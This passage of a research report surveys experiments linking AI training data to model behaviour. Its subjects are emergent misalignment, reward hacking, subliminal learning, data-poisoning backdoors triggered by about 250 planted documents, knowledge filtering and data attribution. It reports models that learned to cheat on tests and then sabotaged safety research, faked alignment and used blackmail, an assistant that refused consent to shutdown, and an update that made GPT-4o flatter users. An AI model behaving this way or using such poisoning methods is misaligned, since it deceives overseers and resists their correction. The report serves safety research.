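Here λ measures how complex a solution is, and the solution with the lower score is more probable. Suppose agreeing with the customer has a loss of 0.501 and a λ of 10, while giving the true answer has a loss of 0.500 and a λ of 20. With 50,000 examples, agreeing scores about 25,158 and truthfulness about 25,216, so the agreeable solution is more probable. With 200,000 examples, agreeing scores about 100,322 and truthfulness about 100,244, so the truthful solution is more probable. The truthful solution fits the data better at both sizes, but it becomes the more probable one only above about 117,000 examples.

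A complete record of training inputs would include the number of examples, but using the formula also requires knowing which solutions the model could reach and how complex each one is, which no such record includes. The formula also describes Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible setting of the parameters, whereas developers adjust one setting step by step. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model did move from a simpler solution to a more complex one during training, but its task was only to fit lines to numbers.

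Proponents of this view consider two objections. The first is that developers have made models useful with almost no theory, so trial and error may be enough. They reply that tinkering also produced the steam engine, but engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed engines to pressures at which accidents killed people. The second is that nobody will ever understand these systems well enough, so effort should go into safeguards around the finished model. They concede that this is quite plausible, but don't regard testing as a sufficient alternative to understanding, since two models can pass the same test and behave differently elsewhere.

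Experiments offer firmer evidence than the theory. Researchers who choose the training data themselves have a more complete record than any regulator, so when a model's behaviour surprises them, it shows how much such a record leaves unexplained.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

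Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so training on code was not enough to cause the problem. Models did not change either when they were trained on insecure code in conversations that presented it as educational. The flaws in the code therefore cannot explain the result on their own, and the apparent reason for writing them also mattered.

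Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect and also found it in a model trained on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This model became misaligned on unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Someone who read all of the misaligned model's training examples would have found nothing harmful in them.

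A public training-data summary would not have revealed these effects. For the insecure code, the entry on types of data would list computer code. A more careful entry might mention security flaws, but it would apply equally to the educational version, which did not have the same effect.

Tan and colleagues also found a way to prevent most of the misalignment. Before fine-tuning, they added a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) to every training example, describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant. When they tested the finished model without this prompt, it showed almost no emergent misalignment but still wrote insecure code. The method also worked on the cheating and unpopular-taste datasets, and with other models.

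A simpler experiment shows the idea behind this technique, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. They trained a model on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Normally, the model would learn both habits. When the training examples began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the finished model answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals. The researchers think the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training does less to change how the model speaks in general.

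An instruction that mentioned the code's flaws worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them failed. Tan and colleagues also wrote instructions that relied on an invented fact, and these worked only if the researchers had first taught the model that fact. The same fine-tuning data can therefore affect two models differently, depending on what each learned earlier.

Some results on inoculated models remain unexplained. If a user tells an inoculated model that it writes insecure code, the broad misalignment can return, even though this instruction did not appear in training and does not ask for malicious behaviour.

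### Two runs with the same summary

A developer could model two fine-tuning runs on this experiment. Both would start from the same model and use the same 6,000 programming requests and flawed answers. They would differ only in the added instruction.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Programming requests and answers | The same |
| Number of examples | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Source | One purchased dataset | The same |
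| Personal information | None | None |
| Instruction before each example (not in the summary) | None | "You are a malicious, evil assistant" |
| Answers to unrelated questions | Noticeably misaligned | Almost no misalignment |

The instruction is about eight tokens long, so it adds about 48,000 tokens to run B. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on those tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or two billionths of the European compute threshold. In practice, neither the training-data summary nor the compute figure would distinguish the two runs.

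An incomplete record could explain this much, since a full log would include the instruction. But a reader who saw the instruction would probably conclude that run B had produced the more dangerous model, when it had produced the less dangerous one. To read the log correctly, she would need to know about inoculation, which researchers learned about by training models and testing them.

### Cheating during reinforcement learning

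Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for passing an automatic check, and a model may find a way to pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that allowed such cheating. The models learned to cheat, and also began to sabotage safety research, pretend to share their developers' aims and reason about harmful goals. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the other misbehaviour.

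Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests incorrect, which left cheating as the way to pass. The instructions included hints on how to cheat, such as making the program exit before the tests ran. In a control version, they closed the loopholes.

The researchers scored each finished model on ten measures of misalignment and averaged the results. The measures included how often the model used blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that could detect misbehaviour, and how often it falsely accused a colleague of breaking financial rules. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the instructions included the statement that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models still cheated but scored about as low as models that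 had never learned to cheat.

But Jose and Stastny report that Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran another replication and found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they tested. Both teams knew which words they had put in the training instructions. Someone who read those words in a third developer's log could not be sure whether the instructions had worked.

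Jose and Stastny then tried to protect the model before reinforcement learning began. They wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents, some 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. They trained Llama on these documents along with ordinary web text. The model then described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea to related questions and defended it in debate.

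After the same reinforcement learning, however, these models were more misaligned than the unprotected ones. They scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and their average was higher on all ten measures. The comparison used only nine runs, four with the documents and five without. Of the 126 ways to divide the runs into groups of those sizes, only this one gives a difference this large, which is the strongest result that so few runs can produce.

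A summary of the training data might have mentioned 200 million tokens of synthetic articles. Even if it had described their content accurately, a reader would naturally have concluded that the articles made the model safer, or at worst had no effect. A test of the model's opinions before reinforcement learning would have supported the same conclusion.

A further experiment had more success. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that models which cheat also tend to judge actions by their consequences. After reinforcement learning, the models that cheated gave more answers based on consequences, as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents can create a new association more easily than they can replace an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that the model probably learned in pretraining. They tested only one model on one set of tasks,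 and say that more documents or better-designed ones might work. Still, their suggestion is a start towards a rule for predicting which interventions will fail.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model could pick up a preference from data that seemed to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the set-up, which they largely followed in their own experiments:

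1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training, the student sometimes names the teacher's favourite animal far more often than before. A training summary might list number sequences written by another model as synthetic data, but it would not mention the teacher's preference for cats, and even an auditor with every sequence would see only numbers. She would need a record of how the developer had instructed the teacher, and would have to know that such an instruction could affect the student.

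Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on sets of 10,000 sequences. They mostly used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. A setting called rank determines the add-on's size. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters.

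How often the student model mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves also depended on the system prompt. Before this training, which used rank 32, the student mentioned wolves 8.9 per cent of the time.

| Name in the system prompt during fine-tuning | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
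| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

These limits make subliminal learning less alarming. A developer who trains all of a model's parameters may never encounter it, and an attacker could not easily rely on it. But in the original study, the effect also appeared when GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models were fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation covers those models.

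These limits also make it harder to predict behaviour from data. The same 10,000 sequences could make a student mention wolves in half of its answers or hardly at all, depending on a technical setting and a name in a prompt. However, Nief and colleagues made real progress in explaining the effect, at least for small models with one artificial trait. When they switched the add-on off only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the preference vanished.

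### A few hundred documents

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change a model's behaviour. Researchers used to measure it as a percentage of the data, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

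The planted documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model produce harmless gibberish. The backdoor did not work with 100 planted documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the model with 13 billion parameters.

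A summary that lists the main sources of data would not reveal such a small amount. Even a large random sample would probably miss it. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest model trained on about 260 million of them, and a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 per cent chance of including any of the 250 documents. An auditor with all the data could find them only if she knew what to look for.

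Anthropic cautions that the result concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that varied in ways they could not explain. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, they created a more serious backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

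Poisoning partly supports the view, because a source's share of the data can be a very poor guide to its influence. Even if 99.9 per cent of a model's data came from reputable sites, the rest may still affect its behaviour. But Souly and colleagues also found that the number of planted documents roughly predicted whether the attack would work on models of quite different sizes. That number is so hard to obtain because the records are inadequate, which is a separate problem from any gap in the science.

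### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

The best evidence that training choices can have predictable effects comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a model would lack dangerous knowledge of biology if developers removed the relevant documents before pretraining. This matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune away the safety measures added in post-training.

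The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, one of them on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strongest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A weaker version sent some of them to a second program, which checked the whole text and kept those it classified as harmless. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so the amount of training could not explain differences in the results.

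The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to making weapons. They did not test whether the models could help someone make a weapon. They found that a model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent for guessing randomly among the four options. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they did not show the options together, so the model could not compare them.

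The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version, but their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models with the best earlier safeguards. Those safeguards, applied after training, disrupted how a model processed dangerous topics, and fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid them.

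In this case, a training record could support a conclusion about capability. If a developer stated what it had filtered out, how, and how much, a reader would have some reason to expect the model to lack that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none has given precise details of its filtering or of how it checked the result. This supports the view that the schemes have struggled because training records lack detail.

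The conclusion would still have limits. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, they used it well, so a model with a search tool could make up for much of what it had not learned. No safeguard the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. The models were also far smaller than leading commercial ones.

O'Brien and colleagues thought that training on false documents about dangerous biology might further reduce the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. They had another model rewrite an existing collection of biology papers to include errors, then added the results to the training data. The false documents often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

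### Pretraining on text about AI

Adding text to the training data might shape a model's tendencies, just as removing text can take away knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI systems that behave badly. They compared the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained with three others of the same size. For one, they removed most discussion of AI from the training data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted either well or badly.

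The researchers tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. For example, a model designing its own successor could follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The researchers had written synthetic documents about situations like those in some of the scenarios, but had not used the other scenarios in writing them. The percentages show how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

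| Pretraining data | Scenarios with related documents | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results seriously challenge the claim that nobody can predict behaviour from data. The researchers predicted the direction of the effects, and documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect even in the scenarios held back. A vague summary could describe the last two models' data in identical words, because both trained on the same web text and the same amount of synthetic text about AI. In this case, one more line on how the AI systems in the documents behaved would have indicated which model was safer.

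After post-training, the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI then chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered one, although someone reading the training record would have ranked it last. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct, but they have not established this.

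The researchers found other results that they could not clearly explain. Adding a small number of documents at the end of pretraining worked about as well as adding ten times as many throughout pretraining. One model seemed to become more aligned while it was still training on documents about badly behaved AI. They wrote that this shows "how nascent our understanding of alignment pretraining dynamics remains". Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, so they did only one of each kind, and some of these results may be due to chance.

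Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting well in a real task. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tested a similar method in 2026. According to Jose and Stastny, the improvement often disappeared after further post-training and did not carry over to more realistic tests. Tice and colleagues themselves found that their documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

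### Why knowledge may be easier to control

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering might work better for knowledge than for tendencies because precise facts tend to appear in only a small share of documents. A model that has never read the melting point of a rare alloy will probably get it wrong. But a model needs no particular fact to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, and it can pick up such habits from more ordinary texts than a developer could remove.

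Filtering harmful text out of pretraining data has produced conflicting results. Two groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text, and their models sometimes became easier to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. One possible explanation is that a model must be trained on some examples of harmful behaviour to recognise and refuse it.

The evidence supports only part of this explanation. Removing knowledge had the intended effect in *Deep Ignorance*, and the effect lasted. Tice and colleagues also changed a tendency as intended by removing text about AI, but the effect was smaller, with misaligned choices falling from 45 to 31 per cent. Filtering toxic text gave mixed results. Adding text has been the least reliable method for both knowledge and tendencies. False documents about biology sometimes increased knowledge, and articles in favour of reward hacking made its side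 effects worse.

The contrast may therefore be due as much to whether text was removed or added as to whether the target was knowledge or a tendency. The evidence also comes from a few experiments with small or medium-sized models, and the success with knowledge was in one field of biology. No one has yet removed a body of knowledge and tried to shape a tendency in the same large commercial model, which would be a fairer test of whether one is more predictable than the other.

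## How far behaviour can be traced to or predicted from training choices

Suppose a bank's chatbot begins advising customers to hide income from the tax authorities. An auditor with a complete, verified training log could search it for texts about tax evasion. She might find thousands, but she could not tell from the log which of them, if any, led to the advice.

Researchers study the link between training and behaviour in two directions. Data attribution starts with a trained model's behaviour and estimates how it would differ if the developer had added or left out particular training examples. Forward prediction starts with a planned training run and estimates how the resulting model will behave.

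### The comparison behind attribution

A researcher who wants to know whether an example affected a model can remove it, retrain the model in the same way and compare the two models. Most attribution methods try to estimate the result of this counterfactual comparison. Retraining for every example in a large training set isn't feasible, since 260 million documents would require 260 million further training runs.

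Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians devised them in the 1970s for simple models, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. For a model trained on N examples, the estimated effect of removing one is:

change in f ≈ (1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here f is the behaviour in question, which has to be a number, such as the probability that the chatbot gives a certain answer. The other terms are:

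- ∇L, the gradient of the removed example's loss, which is how fast that loss changes as each parameter moves. If no small movement would improve the model's fit to an example, the gradient is zero and so is the estimated influence.
- H, the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the average training loss. Where the curvature is high, the loss rises steeply as the parameters move, so the rest of the data holds them in place. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimated movement smaller in those directions.
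- ∇f, which is how fast the behaviour changes as each parameter moves.

A model with one parameter, trained to estimate the average of 2, 4, 6 and 12, shows how this works. The loss on each number is half the squared distance from the estimate, so training gives the mean, 6. At that estimate, the gradient for a number x is 6 − x and the curvature is 1. Removing the 12 should therefore move the estimate by ¼ × (6 − 12) = −1.5, to 4.5. Retraining without the 12 would actually give 4, the mean of the other three numbers.

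| Number removed | Gradient of its loss | Estimated new average | Actual new average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.5 | 6.67 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | −6 | 4.5 | 4 |

The formula gets the direction of every change right, but each estimated change is a quarter too small because the formula extrapolates from the full dataset, in which the removed number still affects the average. For this model, the shortfall is always 1/N of the true change, where N is how many numbers the full dataset contains, so it would hardly matter with a million numbers.

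A second error appears if the behaviour does not change linearly. Suppose f is the model's loss on a new number, 4. When the estimate is 6, the loss and its slope are both 2. The formula predicts that removing the 12 will change the loss by 2 × (−1.5) = −3, which would make it −1. A squared distance cannot be negative, and the loss after real retraining is 0.

### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

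The averaging model has one best answer, and training finds it. A deep network has many solutions that fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before they reach any of them exactly. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the gap between influence estimates and real retraining to five causes:

1. The formula considers a small movement away from the trained parameters. Real retraining starts from the beginning and may arrive at a different solution.
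2. Researchers add a term to the Hessian so that it has an inverse, and this term also keeps the estimated parameters close to the old ones.
3. If training stopped early, much of the change after retraining comes from training for longer, whichever example is missing.
4. The formula extrapolates in a straight line, as it did for the loss on the number 4.
5. Researchers have to approximate the inverse. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, and inverting it would take on the order of 10²⁷ operations, about a hundred times the European compute threshold.

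In tests on image, regression and small language models, the first three causes accounted for most of the gap. In one test, on five networks that recognise handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training images, one at a time, and retrained from scratch each time. They calculated the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in the loss on test images, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means no relation. The five correlations lay between −0.08 and 0.12. Twenty removals make a small sample, and removing one image among thousands has little effect, but this was the task that people had assumed influence functions could do.

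The same estimates did much better, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.99, when the researchers compared them with the results of adjusting the trained network to fit the chosen image less well while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people usually ask. Those answers can help a developer find mislabelled examples, but an auditor who wants to know how a model would have turned out without a certain dataset is asking the usual question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, says the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

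### Influence in a model with 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a project of the AI company Anthropic, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. To make this feasible, they used EK-FAC (George et al., 2018), which approximates the Hessian with less computation. In one case, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers looked for the pretraining passages that most influenced that answer.

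For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about unrelated subjects such as the Anglican church in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passages shared few words with the answer but were related to it in theme. The most influential was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models generalise more abstractly and that the assistant was imitating characters in its training data.

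The study does not show that removing such stories would make the assistant accept being shut down. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so deleting the ten most influential might change very little. The calculation also covered only pretraining, although the assistant had been fine-tuned, and the researchers could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. They compared their estimates with the standard Bae and colleagues had proposed, not with retraining, and left open how well that standard captures what happens in training.

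A passage had a significant estimated influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the estimate fell to nearly zero. An auditor who searched a training set for relevant facts would count both versions, even though one had almost no estimated influence.

### Working backwards through the training run

Researchers now have a standard test of attribution methods, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022 with their work on datamodels (formulas that predict a model's output from the list of examples it trained on):

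1. Remove a random part of the training data, often 1 per cent, and retrain the model.
2. Record how the model's loss on a test item changes.
3. Compare this with the change that the attribution method predicted.
4. Repeat for many random removals and calculate the rank correlation.

*TRAK* (2023) became one of the main methods for larger models. It averages its scores over several models, each trained on a different random part of the data. But *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) applied this test to the best existing methods and found a correlation of only about 0.25 for a small image classifier. For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, the methods did no better than guessing.

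The paper's own method, also called MAGIC, calculates the influence function exactly instead of approximating it. It works backwards from the finished model through every training step, calculating how the final result would have changed if each example had counted slightly more or less. Its correlation was 0.96 on the image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. This is the best evidence so far that someone with a full training log can work out how the data affected a particular output.

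The result behind those numbers is narrow in scope. For the language models, it covers only the fine-tuning data, not the much larger pretraining set. The researchers traced the loss on a single test item, such as one exam question, and did not try to trace a broad tendency like flattery. The correlation also fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20 per cent.

MAGIC adds up the separate effects of training examples, which could mislead an auditor when examples work together. In the experiments on data poisoning, 100 planted documents failed to create a backdoor and 250 succeeded, so the effect of one more document depended on how many others were already in the training data. The method also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures do not. Developers can often avoid this problem by starting the calculation after the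 first few hundred training steps, but the calculation then leaves out whatever the model learned before that point.

In practice, tracing a single output this way takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an auditor would need between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and would have to repeat the calculation for each additional output.

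Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to bring this cost down. Their method traces a mixture of many outputs in one backward pass, then uses a limited number of such mixtures to estimate the influences on each output separately. Every pass also needs an extra calculation running forwards through training. They tested the method on 500 outputs, removing 1 per cent of the data each time:

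| Backward passes for 500 outputs | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | Language model, 92 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The new method beat the other low-compute methods tested, but making only a tenth of the passes still reduced its correlation by more than half. The language model in this test was also trained on only 2,048 examples in the stage under study.

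Other recent work also tests against retraining only at small scale. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses GPT-2, a model from 2019, for its retraining test. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) deals with open-ended writing, where a sentence may take its facts from one source and its style from another. It includes retraining from scratch, but for only four pieces of text. Most of the methods that researchers have applied to very large models therefore remain untested against retraining at that size, and the accurate methods still take too much computation to use there.

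### When many documents teach the same thing

A training example's influence is usually defined as the effect of removing it alone, which can be misleading even when estimated perfectly. If fifty articles state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, a model trained on only forty-nine of them will still give her birthplace correctly. Each article therefore has almost no influence by this definition, although the model learned the fact from the fifty together.

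In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how repetition affects attribution. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns. Because the model could not have learned these facts anywhere else, they knew which documents were responsible for a correct answer. They then measured what share of those documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

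TRAK found about 90 per cent of the documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10 per cent when there were fifty per fact, all worded differently. EK-FAC's share fell from 70 to 45 per cent. When the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the test question, TRAK found almost nothing. A keyword search did well throughout because each invented function had a unique name. An auditor looking for the source of a tendency would have no such name to search for.

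Yu and colleagues found that the evidence in each document lay in a few tokens, and that standard methods obscured it by averaging over the whole text. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. A token that the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence gets only a hundredth of the full weight, even if it states the fact. They removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. On an older benchmark, removing the factor also improved results in a retraining test by up to 4.9 times.

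Attribution therefore failed partly because of a fault that researchers could fix once a precise enough test revealed it. They have yet to show that the fix works on pretraining data, where nobody knows in advance which documents are responsible.

### Choosing data from small runs

Developers usually care less about why the last model behaved as it did than about what to train the next one on. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a position paper, says that attribution should be judged by how much it helps developers choose training data. It also warns that the examples that most influenced a model in the past may not be the best ones to train it on next.

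Developers commonly choose pretraining data by training a small model on each candidate dataset and picking the dataset whose model does best. In 2025, Magnusson and colleagues released DataDecide, a large set of models for measuring how often this works. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 datasets that differed in sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They then compared the datasets in pairs, checking whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at the largest size.

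Comparing models with 150 million parameters showed which of two collections of training data would produce the better large model about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. There are 300 possible pairs among 25 collections, so at that rate a developer would choose wrongly in about 60 of them. Eight methods based on scaling laws did no better than this simple comparison for the same amount of compute. Measuring the probability a small model gave to the correct answer, and not just whether it answered correctly, made it possible to predict the winner on several well-known tests more than 80 per cent of the time with about a ten-thousandth of the large model's compute.

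Some effects of training choices can therefore be predicted. If two training runs differ only in their data, small experiments will usually show which one leads to higher scores. But this prediction requires training and testing models, and nobody could have made it from descriptions of the 25 collections alone. It also concerns capability before post-training, and the largest models in the study were far smaller than leading commercial ones.

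Predictions of behavioural tendencies have a weaker record. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, for example, only some of the predicted effects lasted through post-training.

Even developers can struggle to predict how their training choices will affect a model's behaviour, or to trace that behaviour back to particular choices. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the flattery. OpenAI had made all the changes itself and tested the model before release, yet it failed to predict the result and could afterwards offer only a probable cause. To be certain which of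 four changes was to blame, a developer would have to train the model with each of the 16 possible combinations, several times each to allow for chance.

### Runs that differ only by chance

A training run starts with random parameters and usually processes the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two runs with the same data, method and compute can produce different models if their seeds differ.

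In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues at Google described a problem they called underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in other conditions. For example, they trained several models to detect eye disease in photographs, changing only the random seed. The models did about equally well on photographs like those in the training set, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training set.

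Language models seem fairly stable by comparison, at least when they are small. PolyPythias (van der Wal et al., 2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Most runs developed in very similar ways, though a few were clear outliers. Some abilities depend more on chance, however. Zhao et al. (2025) found that on certain artificial tasks the runs fell into two groups, one that learned the task and one that did not. Larger models were more likely to learn the task, so an apparently sudden leap in ability at a certain size may be a gradual rise in the probability of success.

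Chance affects attribution as well. *f-INE* (2025) reports that attribution scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn change when researchers reshuffle the training data. One example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. A list of sources, such as the one the European template requires, does not record the order of the training data.

Ilyas and Engstrom put the limit that chance sets into a formula. If someone predicts how a model will behave from its training data alone, then on average over many runs:

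squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance between runs

Better methods can reduce the first term but not the second. Suppose five runs on the same data produce models that flatter the user in 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15 per cent of conversations. The average is 10 per cent and the variance is 11.6, so a forecaster who knew the average would still typically be off by about 3.4 percentage points.

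A statement that a dataset makes a model honest is about a distribution, meaning the models that the dataset could produce and how likely each one is. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) define attribution by how removing an example would change the distribution of results, whereas older methods measure the change in a single model or an average.

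Which training example matters most can depend on whether a method looks only at the average prediction or also at how much predictions vary between training runs. In one small experiment, researchers fitted curves to a set of points many times with different seeds. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A method that looks only at averages would have missed the second point, which would matter to a developer who wants reliable results. The demonstrations used very small networks, so it is too early to say how well a method that also measures variation would work on a language model.

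A regulator who wanted to approve a training procedure, and not just one model, would need many runs. If a procedure produced a dangerously deceptive model one time in twenty, ten runs would produce no such model about 60 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in twenty, the regulator would need 59 runs without a dangerously deceptive model. At the earlier estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, 59 runs of that size would cost about $4.1 billion.

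Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by asking about only one model. They fix the starting parameters and the data order, which removes the second term from the formula. A regulator could do the same with a log that includes the seed, and ask how a certain dataset affected the model the company sells. The answer might not hold for the company's next model, even if it is trained on the same data.

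### Attempts at a predictive theory

Some researchers hope to replace trial and error with a theory of how training shapes behaviour. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what such a theory would have to explain. Developers control only a few settings, such as the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step) and the order of the data, and these determine how billions of parameters change during training. According to the agenda, researchers have observed many regularities but "lack a concise, predictive theory" linking them to the individual steps of training.

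UK AISI's agenda lists as an established problem that training runs with identical architectures can reach quite different solutions. Some memorise their data while others generalise, and some may develop deceptive tendencies. UK AISI asks which measurements would distinguish these outcomes, which training conditions lead to each, and whether a developer could notice the difference early enough to intervene. It also asks how much of a model's behaviour in new situations depends on its random starting point. It leaves these questions for others to take up, and the agenda reports no results.

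Another programme, developmental cognitive interpretability, has produced a first experiment. Its proponents want to describe a model by a small number of values or motivations, work out how training changes them, and use them to predict what the model will do in untested situations. They began with simple agents that learn to find objects in a maze. The 24 kinds of object each had a different combination of colour and shape. Each agent learned to seek one kind, such as black pluses, and then another, such as red circles. The researchers then placed it in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it chose.

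The agents' choices followed a pattern even for objects they had never met in training. Agents trained on red diamonds often went for other red objects, for example. The researchers could describe all 276 possible choices between two kinds of object by giving each kind a score:

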